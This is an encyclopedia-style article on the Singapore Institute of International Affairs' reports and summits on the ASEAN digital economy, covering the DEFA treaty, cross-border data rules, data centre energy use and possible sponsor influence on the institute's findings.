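# The Singapore Institute of International Affairs on the ASEAN digital economy

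## The institute and the agreement it writes about

The Singapore Institute of International Affairs (SIIA) is a private, non-profit think tank that dates from 1962 and works on politics, economic policy and sustainability in Southeast Asia. Since the COVID-19 pandemic it has also published reports and held meetings on the region's digital economy: online trade, electronic payments, and the data that companies send across borders to make both possible. Much of this work concerns rules that the governments of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) were negotiating over the same years. On 14 November 2026 they signed the result, the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a binding regional treaty. (An American trade body, the Software and Information Industry Association, has the same initials and also writes about digital policy. It is a different organisation.)

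### How a foreign-affairs institute came to digital policy

SIIA's chairman, Simon Tay, is an associate professor of law at the National University of Singapore. The institute's ASEAN programme, which studies how the region's politics and economic policy affect business and investment, produces the digital reports. In a media release, SIIA (2022) said the programme had earlier focused mainly on Myanmar and Indonesia, whose government agencies it had advised, and that its main forums brought together ministers and company executives. Since 2024 the institute has also coordinated a yearly summit of ASEAN think tanks.

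The pandemic changed SIIA's subject matter. Singapore's government set up an Emerging Stronger Taskforce to plan the country's recovery, and SIIA served as its "knowledge partner". In that role it wrote *New Horizons*, a report on Singapore's strategy abroad, and launched it at a forum on 9 September 2021. The conference record, *Seeking Recovery amid COVID-19* (2021), gives a good idea of who the institute associates with. Desmond Lee, a minister and co-chair of the taskforce, gave the opening keynote, and his co-chair, the head of the port operator PSA International, sat on a panel. A second panel, on digitalisation, consisted of executives from Google, Huawei and the ride-hailing company Grab, and its moderator worked for LinkedIn and held a fellowship at SIIA. Lee used his speech to promote Singapore's digital economy agreements, which are treaties on digital trade rules and compatible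 systems.

Two reports on the ASEAN digital economy followed, in 2022 and 2023. In his foreword to the later one, *Building a Digital-Green ASEAN* (Wau and Kong, 2023), Tay acknowledges that although SIIA follows trends in technology, its staff "are not, as such, specialized in technology or the digital economy". For its research, SIIA held closed-door roundtables and interviews with officials and companies between September 2022 and April 2023, and its researchers travelled to Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. Such research can record what regulators and businesses worry about, often earlier than official statistics do, but it is a poor way to find out how much a given rule costs or whether a technical standard works.

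Huawei, Amazon Web Services, Google, SAP and the Hinrich Foundation sponsored the 2022 report. Huawei also sponsored the 2023 report, with Microsoft, Equinix, Tata Consultancy Services and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency that co-organised the trade event where SIIA launched both reports. The 2021 forum's sponsors came mostly from banking, property and industry, but they also included Huawei. The sponsor lists give no amounts, so they don't show how much of the institute's budget comes from such companies. Several of the sponsors sell cloud services and would find it cheaper to serve many countries from a few data centres, which gives them a commercial interest in freer data flows. Equinix's interest is less clear because it rents out data centre space, and rules that force companies to store data locally can bring it customers. Wau and Kong state that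 the views in their report are their own, and nothing in the sponsor lists contradicts that, but some of the businesses that SIIA reports as wanting freer data flows helped to fund the report.

### One small company and three sets of rules

Online shopping is growing across Southeast Asia, but businesses still face different rules in each country, as Euronews noted in *ASEAN signs deal to ease digital trade across Southeast Asia* (2026). These differences can affect trade even in ordinary goods such as soap.

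A hypothetical soap maker in Malaysia has ten employees, keeps its customer records on one server in Malaysia, and sells through distributors in Thailand and the Philippines. The legal rules in this example are also invented and do not describe what those countries actually require. When someone in Bangkok places an order, the Thai distributor sends the customer's name, address and phone number to Malaysia so that the company can ship the parcel and deal with any complaint. This transfer is a cross-border data flow, and Thai privacy law applies to it because it contains personal data.

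Suppose Thailand permits the transfer only if the recipient protects the data about as well as Thai law would. The soap maker then needs a way to prove that it does. Suppose the Philippines goes further and requires companies to store Filipino customers' records inside the country, which is called data localisation. The soap maker then has to rent a server in Manila, split its customer list in two, and find out whether its bookkeeper in Malaysia may open a Filipino customer's file. Governments adopt such rules for reasons that include privacy, national security and a general wish to control data about their own citizens. The rules are spreading, according to Rafitrandi and Setiawan (2026) in *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question*, a commentary for the Indonesian think tank CSIS.

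Most of these costs are fixed, so they are harder on small firms. If the extra server and the lawyer come to US$20,000 a year, they equal a tenth of the revenue of a company that sells US$200,000 worth of soap abroad. For a company that sells US$1 billion, the same bill is 0.002 per cent. Rafitrandi and Setiawan write that multinationals can live with incompatible digital rules, while for small companies the rules are a significant barrier to selling in the region at all. They put the total compliance cost at US$15–20 billion a year. That figure comes from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies that would benefit from lighter rules, so it is probably best treated as a rough indication of scale.

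Eleven legislatures are unlikely to pass identical laws, though doing so would solve the soap maker's problem. Interoperability is a more modest goal. Each country keeps its own law, and governments arrange for compliance in one country to count at least partly in another. Two existing tools take this approach.

The first is the ASEAN Model Contractual Clauses, a set of voluntary, ready-made contract terms. The soap maker and its Thai distributor copy them into their agreement, which commits the soap maker to protecting the records it receives. Neither company has to pay a lawyer to draft such terms from scratch. But a contract cannot override a statute, so if Philippine law requires local storage, the clauses will not allow the Filipino records to leave the country.

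The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules system (Global CBPR) certifies companies instead. The soap maker would have its data-protection practices assessed against a common standard and could then show the certificate to partners in any participating country. One assessment is easier than negotiating separately with forty distributors, but it may not be worth the trouble for only two. The certificate may count for little in countries that do not take part, and, like the clauses, it does not exempt the company from a localisation law.

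### From the e-commerce agreement to DEFA

DEFA will replace the ASEAN Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which covers some of the same subjects. ASEAN's members signed that agreement in 2019, and it entered into force in 2021. (A timeline in Wau and Kong's report gives 2018 as the year of signing, but Singapore's trade ministry dates the agreement to 2019.)

The plan for a broader treaty dates from 2021, when ASEAN's leaders called for a coordinated approach to digital transformation and committed themselves, in the Bandar Seri Begawan Roadmap, to negotiating DEFA (ASEAN, 2023). Negotiations opened in September 2023 under Thailand's leadership. On 24 October 2025, after fourteen rounds, ASEAN (2025) announced their "substantial conclusion", but the following March a Philippine official told BusinessWorld that delegates were still negotiating several articles. In early May 2026 ministers meeting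 in Cebu told their officials to settle the remaining issues. The officials did so in Manila on 27–29 May, and ASEAN (2026) declared the talks closed the next day.

Ministers signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. The next day, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines, which chaired ASEAN that year, handed the signed document to the association's secretary-general, as Nuval (2026) reported in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*.

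All eleven ASEAN members probably signed DEFA, including Timor-Leste. Timor-Leste became the eleventh member on 26 October 2025, according to ASEAN's own history. Shortly before that, the Indonesian minister Airlangga Hartarto had said that Timor-Leste might need more time to complete its domestic legal framework before joining the agreement, according to Vietnam's Ministry of Industry and Trade. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), citing the Philippine News Agency, later reported that the trade ministers of all eleven members signed. That report is second-hand and does not mention Timor-Leste by name.

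DEFA enters into force 180 days after signing, according to a release from Singapore's trade ministry cited in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026). *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) gives the same rule. Counting from 14 November 2026, the 180th day is 13 May 2027. Yet the headline on Cepeda's article has the agreement starting "from early 2027". The phrase may well come from Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, who told reporters at the signing that he hoped for entry into force in early 2027, as AsiaOne reported in *ASEAN digital economy deal to boost payments, trade and business opportunities* (2026). Mid-May is the better date to use, but the Philippine official who spoke to BusinessWorld in March expected the treaty to go through domestic approval in the various member countries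 after signing, and through ratification in the Philippines. The text was not yet public on 15 November, so it was unclear how those procedures fit with a fixed 180-day period. A member that is slow to ratify could conceivably be bound later than the others.

As for what the treaty covers, ASEAN's statement of May 2026 lists:

- buying and selling online, including across borders
- the handling of data and the protection of privacy
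- electronic means of paying and of proving identity
- joint work on cybersecurity, and the safety of people online
- competition between companies
- artificial intelligence and other new technologies
- the movement of digital workers between countries

ASEAN projects a regional digital economy of about US$1 trillion by 2030 on current trends, and cites studies in which DEFA could double that to US$2 trillion. The baseline looks optimistic. Cepeda quotes a newer projection by Google, the Singapore state investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain of US$368 billion in 2026 and more than US$1 trillion only by 2035. The 2022 edition of the same companies' report, which Wau and Kong cite, projected US$1 trillion in 2030. Starting from US$368 billion, the region would need to grow by about 53 per cent a year for four years to reach US$2 trillion in 2030. The studies may be counting different things,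 which would make this comparison unfair but would also make the doubling hard to interpret.

### Members may move at different speeds

ASEAN's members differ widely in digital infrastructure, regulation and the readiness of their businesses, and Gan called these differences the main difficulty in carrying out the agreement. Under DEFA, countries that are ready may therefore start a project together while the rest join later. Gan said the aim is to avoid moving at the pace of the slowest member. He gave the example of a few governments agreeing to let data flow in one sector, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. The early candidates are less contentious: digital payments, digital identities that let companies check whom they are trading with, and electronic trade documents.

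In 2019, ASEAN's central banks adopted a framework that encouraged pairs of countries to connect their retail payment systems, and in 2022 Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand signed up to a joint scheme. Between several of these countries, shoppers can now scan a QR code abroad and pay from an account at home. Rafitrandi and Setiawan regard this as the model for DEFA, and it shows that a few willing members can build something that others later find worth joining. But a payment link has a narrow technical purpose, and central banks ran the process. Data rules involve privacy regulators, security agencies and legislatures, any of which may prefer to wait.

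The effect on the soap maker depends a good deal on which countries go first. If Malaysia and Thailand open a data arrangement for retail without the Philippines, the Thai half of the business gets easier, but the company still pays for its server in Manila.

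## What the reports and policy brief argue about data and trade rules

In 2022 and 2023 SIIA's staff wrote two reports and a policy brief on the rules for digital trade. All three favour rules that work across borders. The reports are based on interviews and closed meetings, and the brief is an argument about trade agreements and geopolitics.

### The 2022 report and the risk of splintering

Companies supplied much of the material for SIIA's *Charting ASEAN’s Digital Future* (2022). The institute interviewed them and held three closed-door roundtables between November 2021 and April 2022, then launched the report on 1 June. The second roundtable, on 1 March 2022, dealt with cross-border data flows and was attended by senior people from government and business, according to SIIA's *Digital Roundtable 2* (2022). Huawei was the only "platinum" sponsor, and the other four sponsors, including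 the Hinrich Foundation, which promotes trade, were "gold". The report also profiles the digital plans of Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, the countries with the largest projected online markets in ASEAN for 2025, according to Hinrich Foundation's *Charting ASEAN's digital future* (2022).

The Tech For Good Institute, in *The Emerging Policy Challenges to ASEAN’s Digital Future*, summarised the findings as four obstacles to growth. Trade and investment rules had gaps, and governments were slow to coordinate their data policies, which made the region less attractive as a market. Rural areas had worse infrastructure than cities. Digital systems might splinter into versions that could not work together. The sector's environmental and social costs also needed new rules. (The Tech For Good Institute calls SIIA a partner and agrees with its findings, so its summary is a friendly one.)

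To address these obstacles, SIIA called for digital skills training, especially for small companies; interoperable rules and standards on cross-border data; and joint work on the digital economy's social and environmental effects, including work on greener data centres. It also wanted more forums, like those it provides itself, where companies could talk to the region's regulators.

The report uses "splintering" for two different problems. The first is that ASEAN governments write incompatible laws, mostly for domestic reasons. The second is that the United States and China compete over equipment, supply chains and trade rules, which may force other countries to align with one of them. Jessica Wau, who runs SIIA's digital work with Tay, said at the launch that ASEAN "does not want to be forced to choose between sides". A common ASEAN privacy standard would help with the incompatible laws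 but would do very little about a country's dependence on American chips or Chinese network equipment.

### The policy brief on digital economy agreements

Tay and Wau (2022) discussed the great-power problem in *Asia and digital economy agreements*, a policy brief for the European University Institute in Florence. Tay had spoken on the same subject at a conference there on 22 March 2022, according to SIIA's *The geopolitics and economics of technology in the Indo-Pacific* (2022).

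The brief, subtitled "necessity and uncertainty", argues that digital economy agreements are necessary because existing trade treaties predate much of the digital economy. For example, when a company in Singapore emails an invoice to a customer in Australia, an ordinary trade agreement may set the tariff on the goods, but it does not settle whether the customer's software can read the invoice or whether a court would accept its electronic signature. Digital economy agreements cover these matters. Participants in an SIIA roundtable in April 2023 made much the same case, according to notes by the Hinrich Foundation (2023). They said that global trade rules are dated, and that the newer agreements try to make trade digital from end to end and to build trust in the systems behind it.

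Singapore signed a partnership agreement with New Zealand and Chile in 2020, and Wau and Kong list later agreements with Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea. All of these partners are outside ASEAN. SIIA hopes the agreements will serve as "pathfinders" for the region, but by 2023 Singapore had signed none with its neighbours, only non-binding memorandums of understanding with Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand and Laos. *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade* (Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei, 2024) describes the agreements as a wave led by Singapore, so the model SIIA prefers is also its home government's policy.

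The uncertainty comes from the rivalry between the United States and China, which Tay and Wau regard as especially acute for blocs such as ASEAN, where the two powers may compete directly. Digital economy agreements spread by adding partners. If each power promotes its own technology and trade rules, a country that has joined one side's network may find it hard to join the other's, and the agreements stop spreading between the two networks.

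Tay and Wau also consider how countries can cope with this. Around the same time, participants in SIIA's April 2023 roundtable suggested starting with bilateral arrangements and extending the successful ones to all of ASEAN. They also wanted DEFA to be centred on ASEAN, compatible with international standards and flexible enough to accommodate different technologies. This approach seems sensible for technical standards, but it gives less protection when a large power applies pressure by other means, such as tariffs or export controls.

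This kind of pressure has since grown. ISDP (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, finds that both powers increasingly use digital infrastructure and data governance to exert influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that over-reliance on Chinese technology could weaken ASEAN's position in a crisis, such as one in the South China Sea. It adds that Malaysia and Singapore face competing controls on semiconductors.

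American demands are more awkward for SIIA's argument. ISDP's *Digital Integration under Pressure* says that these include unrestricted commercial data flows with trusted partners and no rules that disadvantage US digital companies, and that they have narrowed many ASEAN governments' choices. In 2022 SIIA could present freer data flows as good economics and the rivalry as a threat to them. Now one of the rivals is demanding freer flows, so a government that opens up for economic reasons may appear to be giving way to Washington. In *ASEAN Hedges With Pax Silica*, an article about an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, Simanjuntak suggests that ASEAN might respond by using DEFA to negotiate as a bloc. That would take more unity than the members have usually shown on data.

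### The 2023 case for letting data move

For *Building a Digital-Green ASEAN*, SIIA spoke to many more officials. The end of pandemic travel restrictions had made its research trips abroad possible. (SIIA's *Creating a “Digital-Green” Ecosystem is Critical for ASEAN* (2023), the media release for the launch on 6 June, dates the start of the interviews to September 2021, a year earlier than the report does. This is probably a slip, since it would put the start before the interviews for the first report.)

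Most of the report's ten recommendations concern energy, carbon markets, supply chains and skills. The argument about cross-border data takes up only two pages, but it is the part most directly relevant to DEFA.

It begins with the reasons why governments restrict data. From their trips, Wau and Kong list four concerns:

- privacy and the protection of personal data, under which they also put cyberattacks, scams and fake news
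- national security, and in particular foreign interference in domestic affairs
- loss of control over data
- harm to the domestic economy, including unfair competition between multinationals and small local companies

Interviews are a good way to compile such a list because an official can explain why a ministry wants a rule. The country profiles give concrete examples. Indonesia relaxed its localisation rules in 2019 so that they mainly cover government data, but banks, insurers and other financial companies must still store data locally. Vietnam has tightened its rules, and recent decrees require some digital service providers to open a local office and store data in the country, partly so that the authorities can enforce other rules. Vietnamese officials worry about scams and misinformation, but also about political speech and the taxation of foreign companies.

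Wau and Kong then claim that in the long run, open data flows benefit a country more than protection does, because they attract foreign investment. They argue that localisation makes digital trade less efficient and imposes substantial costs on everyone involved. They give no estimate for this comparison and cite no study that makes it, and just before making it they observe that the value of data flows is hard to quantify because data is intangible. Their conclusion may well be right, but it is hard to see how they could know how large either benefit is. The prospect of foreign investment could also support localisation, since a company that has to store data in Vietnam may respond by investing in a data centre there.

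Tham, a visiting senior fellow at ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, another research centre in Singapore, argues that a framework for the ASEAN digital economy will require more and better evidence of how digital commitments affect each member's economy, because governments cannot properly weigh costs against benefits without it. Kelsey (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges for ASEAN and East Asia*, examines the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, the trade agreement between ASEAN and five other countries including China and Japan. She considers its approach to e-commerce prudent because it leaves governments the flexibility to develop their own policies while the technology is changing.

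The disagreement is partly about how much harm waiting does. Delay hurts small exporters if fragmented rules already keep them out of neighbouring markets, but a government that cannot yet tell which powers it will need takes a risk by making a binding promise. Participants in the April 2023 roundtable seem to have been much more concerned about delay. According to the Hinrich Foundation's notes, ASEAN members "need to understand the merit" of free data flows for their own businesses as well as for big technology companies. This implies that reluctant governments don't understand the case, although some may understand it and disagree.

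Wau and Kong do not ask governments to drop their safeguards. They point to privacy laws in Singapore and Thailand, which allow a company to send personal data abroad if it will have at least equal protection there. ASEAN's Model Contractual Clauses are voluntary, which makes it hard to track how many companies use them, and Wau and Kong conclude that use "appears to be low at best". They have no figure, but interviews can reasonably pick this up because companies know whether they use the clauses. It would have been worth asking why use is low as well, since publicity might help if small companies have never heard of the clauses, but not if companies avoid them because a localisation law would still block the transfer.

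Wau and Kong advise ASEAN members to consider joining the Global CBPR certification system, which would also help companies send data outside the region. In 2020, Singapore recognised certificates from the system's forerunner, run by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Wau and Kong add that certification gives businesses a competitive advantage, citing an article by the compliance firm Schellman. They hope that DEFA will include some of these standards, "either in part or full", so that businesses have clearer rules.

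Contract clauses and certificates mostly address the first of the four concerns, because they can show that a company looks after personal data properly. They do not reassure a security agency that fears foreign interference, or a ministry that wants local companies to catch up with multinationals. A certificate held by a company in Singapore also does little for a Vietnamese official who wants the data within reach of Vietnamese law enforcement. For those concerns, the case depends on the claim about long-run benefits, which is the least supported step in the argument.

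The evidence for paperless trade is better. Wau and Kong cite an International Chamber of Commerce estimate that a cross-border transaction requires an average of 36 documents and 240 copies. They also describe the ASEAN Single Window, which customs authorities use to exchange trade documents electronically. In 2022 it handled more than a million electronic certificates of origin, which prove where goods were made, and saved about US$150 million, or somewhat less than US$150 per certificate. The savings figure is official and may be generous, but it was measured on a system that already exists.

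### Five issues for DEFA, and a green chapter

When the 2023 report appeared, negotiations on DEFA had not yet begun. From their research, Wau and Kong expected the agreement to address five issues:

- making the region ready to innovate in digital technology
- infrastructure and affordable internet access
- data flows within ASEAN
- collaboration between governments and companies
- mapping how ready each member is and setting priorities accordingly

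Only data flows are a typical subject for binding trade rules. The others look more like a development programme, and a treaty can far more easily oblige a government to accept electronic signatures than to provide cheap broadband. Indonesia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had a list closer to a trade negotiator's: digital trade and standards, payments and identification, cybersecurity and data protection, and skills. Wau and Kong also say that DEFA needs clear standards and could borrow from existing digital economy agreements.

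Wau and Kong also suggest a green chapter in DEFA, because ASEAN's digital plans had no such chapter and did not explain how digital tools might serve environmental goals. As a modest first step, they want "sufficient rhetoric and discussion" of the link between the two in ASEAN's existing bodies. After that, governments could add the chapter or work through the task force that handles ASEAN's economic integration. Adding the chapter would also have given negotiators another subject on which they might disagree. Wau and Kong do not draft any provisions, but their other recommendations include some obvious candidates, such as common efficiency standards for data centres, green building certificates and compatible rules for carbon credits.

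### Would freer data flows save energy?

One of the report's arguments joins its two themes. If companies may send data abroad, they do not have to store it in every country where they operate. The region then needs fewer data centres, and so, according to Wau and Kong, less energy to run them. (In the same chapter they write that cross-border data flows help data centres expand in ASEAN. Both could be true if the buildings move to a few large hubs, but the second effect makes the total saving less certain.)

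The usual measure of a data centre's efficiency is its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power the facility draws divided by the power its computing equipment uses. A perfect score is 1.0. The power that doesn't go to computing equipment goes mostly to cooling, ventilation and backup power systems. When Singapore lifted its moratorium on new data centres, it invited applications for a pilot scheme that required a PUE below 1.30. Wau and Kong put the PUE of highly efficient facilities below 1.20 and that of Google's at close to 1.10.

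This comparison uses a fixed computing load of 10 megawatts (MW), running all year, at a PUE of 1.3 and at an assumed 1.6 for a less efficient facility. Total power is the load multiplied by the PUE.

| Buildings | PUE | Total power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 MW | 1.6 | 16 MW | 140.2 GWh |
| Five of 2 MW each | 1.6 | 16 MW | 140.2 GWh |
| One of 10 MW | 1.3 | 13 MW | 113.9 GWh |
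| Five of 2 MW each | 1.3 | 13 MW | 113.9 GWh |

Lowering the PUE from 1.6 to 1.3 saves about 26 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year, or 19 per cent, but moving from five buildings to one saves nothing if the PUE stays the same.

Emissions also depend on the power source. Suppose the efficient facility is on a coal-heavy grid that emits an assumed 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and the inefficient one is on a cleaner grid that emits an assumed 0.4 tonnes. The efficient facility then causes about 80,000 tonnes a year and the inefficient one about 56,000. At these two PUEs, moving the load to the more efficient building raises emissions if its grid is more than about 1.23 times as carbon-intensive as the other's. Free data flows let companies choose the location, but they may do so for cheap land or fast connections.

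A better version of the argument is that large facilities are often more efficient than small ones, so consolidation can lower the average PUE. Localisation may also make companies keep duplicate copies and idle servers, which would increase the computing load. If duplication raised the load from 10 to 11 MW, total power at a PUE of 1.3 would rise from 13 to 14.3 MW. Wau and Kong don't estimate how much duplication localisation causes, and they note that operators are already building small "edge" data centres outside big cities to shorten response times. Their separate proposals for common PUE standards and cross-border trade in renewable power address the energy problem much more directly.

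### What the sponsors and the participants could influence

SIIA's reports recommend open data flows, which benefit cloud companies. At least two of the 2022 sponsors also took an interest in the DEFA negotiations. *The outlook for ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2024) describes a discussion of the negotiations that the Hinrich Foundation hosted and Amazon Web Services took part in. This does not show that any sponsor changed what the reports say. Singapore's government and many trade specialists hold the same view without payment from Huawei or Google, and SIIA might have reached it without sponsorship too.

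The sponsors' presence is easier to see in the choice of examples. In the part of the 2023 report on greener data centres, the companies that Wau and Kong cite as examples of good practice are Microsoft, Google (with its sister company DeepMind), Equinix and Huawei. All of them either sponsored one of the two reports or belong to the same group as a sponsor. One source for Equinix's cooling system in Singapore is an advertorial by Equinix.

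The Hinrich Foundation, which says it "partially supported" the 2022 report, leaves responsibility for it with the authors in a disclaimer. Wau and Kong's disclaimer does the same for their report. The disclaimers don't include information about who suggested the topics or the guests.

The list of participants in the 2023 research is more reassuring. The more than sixty organisations included the ASEAN Secretariat, Thailand's data-protection regulator and thirteen ministries from Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Several of these bodies write or enforce the rules that the sponsors want relaxed. The report also recommends measures that could cost data centre companies money, such as stricter efficiency standards.

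Even so, eight of the two reports' nine sponsors are listed as participants, all except Tata Consultancy Services. The list includes no obvious consumer or digital-rights group, and no government body from the other six countries then in ASEAN. Much of the argument is made on behalf of small companies, but they are represented mostly through business associations.

Closed-door discussions probably made officials franker, but they also prevent readers from checking who held which view. Wau and Kong credit their list of concerns to "research from trips", so readers can't tell a worry shared by ten ministries from one mentioned by a single company. They could have fixed this without naming anyone by reporting how many officials and how many companies raised each concern.

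## Summits, focus groups and later reports, and how they handle AI

SIIA held closed meetings to research its 2022 and 2023 reports. Since 2024 it has also organised meetings of the ASEAN Think Tanks Summit (ATTS), which end in a memorandum to ASEAN's governments. Over three years, the summit's digital agenda has moved from trade to online scams to artificial intelligence.

### How the summit works

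SIIA organises the summit for the ASEAN Institutes of Strategic and International Studies (ASEAN-ISIS), a network that dates from 1988 and has one think tank from each member state. The ASEAN Charter lists the network as an accredited body, and the ASEAN Secretariat supports the summit. Diplomats call this kind of meeting Track II, an unofficial discussion among experts that is meant to feed into official talks. The participants don't negotiate for their governments. Almost a hundred people from member states and outside partners came to each of the first two summits, both in Jakarta.

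Governments pay for much of the ASEAN Think Tank Summit. Germany's foreign ministry helped to fund the first one, according to ASEAN (2024). For the second, SIIA's *2nd ASEAN Think Tank Summit* (2025) also lists Australia, Switzerland and two Singaporean ministries as funders. Technology companies are therefore less prominent among the summit's funders than among the sponsors of SIIA's reports. But Singapore's government, which helps to fund the summit, has its own position on digital trade.

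Much of the work happens before the summit, when a think tank takes charge of a subject and convenes a focus group, often online. On 28 August 2026, for example, experts from governments, companies and research institutes discussed a draft brief on energy security, which the organisers planned to refine for the summit seventeen days later (SIIA, 2026). Participants at the summit then debate the recommendations, and the outcome goes into a policy memorandum. SIIA sends the memorandum to the ASEAN Secretariat and the Permanent Representatives (the member states' ambassadors to ASEAN) shortly before the national leaders meet.

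This is a reasonable way to find out what invited experts can agree on, but it is much harder for an outsider to judge how good the agreement is. The texts of the three memorandums do not appear to be public, and the organisers rarely attribute opinions to anyone in their accounts, so readers cannot tell whether a recommendation survived a long argument or simply went unopposed. It is also hard to trace what the ambassadors did with the memorandums.

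### From digital trade to scams

The first summit, on 10 September 2024, had the best chance of influencing DEFA because the negotiations were only about halfway through. One panel covered digital supply chains, DEFA's role in cross-border trade, and skills. Its moderators came from SIIA and the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA), a research body in Jakarta.

According to ERIA's *Inaugural ASEAN Think Tanks Summit 2024* (2024), the panel's recommendations included:

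- regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision
- similar cybercrime rules across ASEAN
- digital infrastructure that member states share, particularly to help small companies
- teaching people to understand content made by generative AI

Participants also discussed protectionism in the DEFA talks and proposed capacity building with government involvement as a remedy. This would help governments that restrict data because they lack the staff to supervise foreign companies, but it would do little about those that restrict data to favour local companies. ERIA does not report which kind the participants had in mind.

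By the second summit, on 2 October 2025, the treaty was almost finished. The digital topic that year was trust, which mostly meant scams, one of the worries officials had described to SIIA for its 2023 report. The Tech for Good Institute, which leads the summit's digital work, presented a paper on the subject. *Building Digital Trust and Resilience for an Inclusive Digital Economy* (2025) cites an estimate that scams cost the region US$23.6 billion in 2024. If that is even roughly right, scams cost more than incompatible digital rules, which an industry estimate puts at US$15–20 billion a year.

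A scammer can work in one country, host a website in a second and find victims in a third. The speakers therefore wanted ASEAN to build a platform for sharing scam intelligence in real time, and to hold joint exercises in which police forces practise making arrests and recovering stolen money. They also wanted schools to teach digital literacy. As an example of public–private work, they cited US$5 million from Google's charitable arm, Google.org, for scam prevention aimed at three million people.

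A preparatory roundtable took place the previous May. The Tech for Good Institute's *Building Resilience Against Scams and Fraud* (2025) lists eighteen participants, nine of whom worked for ministries or regulators in Brunei and Laos. The meeting also covered Cambodia, but the list includes nobody from a Cambodian ministry or regulator.

In the Cambodian part of the discussion, participants made the most technical AI proposal in the summit's published record, suggesting that phone companies use federated learning to detect scams. Each company trains a copy of the same model on its own customer records, without sharing them, and sends only the parameter changes to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes, weighted by how much data each company has, and updates the shared model.

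This could in principle suit countries with data localisation laws, because companies in several countries could learn from the scams each had encountered without exporting the records. The parameter changes can still reveal something about the underlying data, so a privacy regulator might object. The published accounts of the roundtable and the summit panel do not mention scammers' use of AI, for example to imitate a relative's voice.

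### AI as a way to save energy and a reason to need more

SIIA's earlier writing on AI was about the climate. Wau and Kong's 2023 report gives AI a two-paragraph section and otherwise mentions it only in passing, in references to shipping routes and automated cranes. They write that AI has been "proven" useful for sustainability and cite an estimate by the consultancy PwC that it could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4 per cent in 2030, or 2.4 billion tonnes. Those figures imply total emissions of 60 billion tonnes, so the estimate must be for the whole world, and it does not show how much of the cut would occur in Southeast Asia. It is also a projection, so it cannot prove that AI has already been useful.

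Wau and Kong's company example is a Huawei system that monitors soil and crop yields. They also suggest that AI could help policymakers by connecting climate models to the decisions that depend on them. They end by cautioning that trust, or assurance, is a key part of using AI and has "yet to be completely accepted". They don't explain who lacks this trust or what would provide it. None of the report's ten main recommendations is about AI.

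SIIA's special report *Powering the Digital Future* starts from AI's energy use. SIIA consulted businesses, governments and civil society for the report, with support from Equinix, which had also sponsored the 2023 report. It lists generative AI and blockchain among the causes of the rapid growth in data centres. Its main recommendation is that ASEAN countries secure enough green energy to run their data centres. To do this, SIIA proposes more research and investment in emerging energy sources, as well as cross-border energy infrastructure and smart grids, which use digital controls to balance supply and demand.

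Both views of AI can be correct, but the extra computing that AI requires can easily outweigh the energy it saves. One source for the 2023 report is an announcement by DeepMind that its software had cut the cooling bill of Google's data centres by 40 per cent. A data centre with a computing load of 10 megawatts (MW) might draw 13 MW in total, including 2 MW for cooling. Cutting the power for cooling by 40 per cent would save 0.8 MW and bring the total down to 12.2 MW. If the computing load then grew by about 6.6 per cent and the overhead grew in proportion, the total would return to 13 MW. A popular new AI service could cause that much growth quickly.

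SIIA mostly takes the growth of data centres as given and looks for ways to power them. A government might also ask how many data centres it should host, since they compete with households and factories for clean electricity. The report's first chapter, on establishing ASEAN as a digital hub, suggests that SIIA favours more of them. Equinix would also benefit from a larger supply of clean power, although that doesn't make the recommendation a bad one.

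### Multinationals and *Tested Through Turmoil*

SIIA's next report to cover AI, *Tested Through Turmoil*, is mainly about Singapore's competitiveness. SIIA launched it on 3 August 2026 at a forum attended by more than 320 people, according to SIIA (2026). For the report, SIIA drew on its own analysis and on roundtables with multinational companies, and it passed the companies' views to a committee of the government's Economic Strategy Review. Equinix's Singapore business and the chemicals company Evonik supported the report.

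The download page for SIIA's *Tested Through Turmoil* lists AI among the areas its twelve recommendations cover, along with the workforce, costs and regional cooperation. The media release, *Singapore’s Competitiveness Depends on Deepening Links with ASEAN*, gives only a little more detail. It recommends that Singapore strengthen its engagement with multinationals on AI adoption, and that investors based there learn more about neighbouring countries' digital plans. SIIA expects that AI data centres, among other activities, could go to places such as the Malaysian state of Johor and the Indonesian islands near Singapore.

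The release contains little about digital integration and does not mention DEFA or cross-border data flows, even though the idea of putting data centres in neighbouring countries partly depends on them. At the launch, Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, called on ASEAN countries to share data for growth, according to a Straits Times headline on SIIA's list of press coverage.

### AI skills for small companies

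For the third summit, the Tech for Good Institute convened an online focus group on 12 August 2026, nine days after the launch. The group discussed AI from the point of view of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). SIIA (2026) described the subject of the discussion as the barriers to meaningful AI adoption, including poor infrastructure, lack of trust and a shortage of suitable support.

The participants came from Singapore, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Laos and Timor-Leste. None came from Indonesia, ASEAN's largest economy. A group photo in the Tech for Good Institute's *Building the AI Capabilities Southeast Asia’s SMEs Need to Stay Competitive* (2026) names fifteen people, seven of whom work for that institute or for SIIA. Such a small group may be enough for a discussion of practical obstacles, but agreement within it is weak evidence of what companies across the region want.

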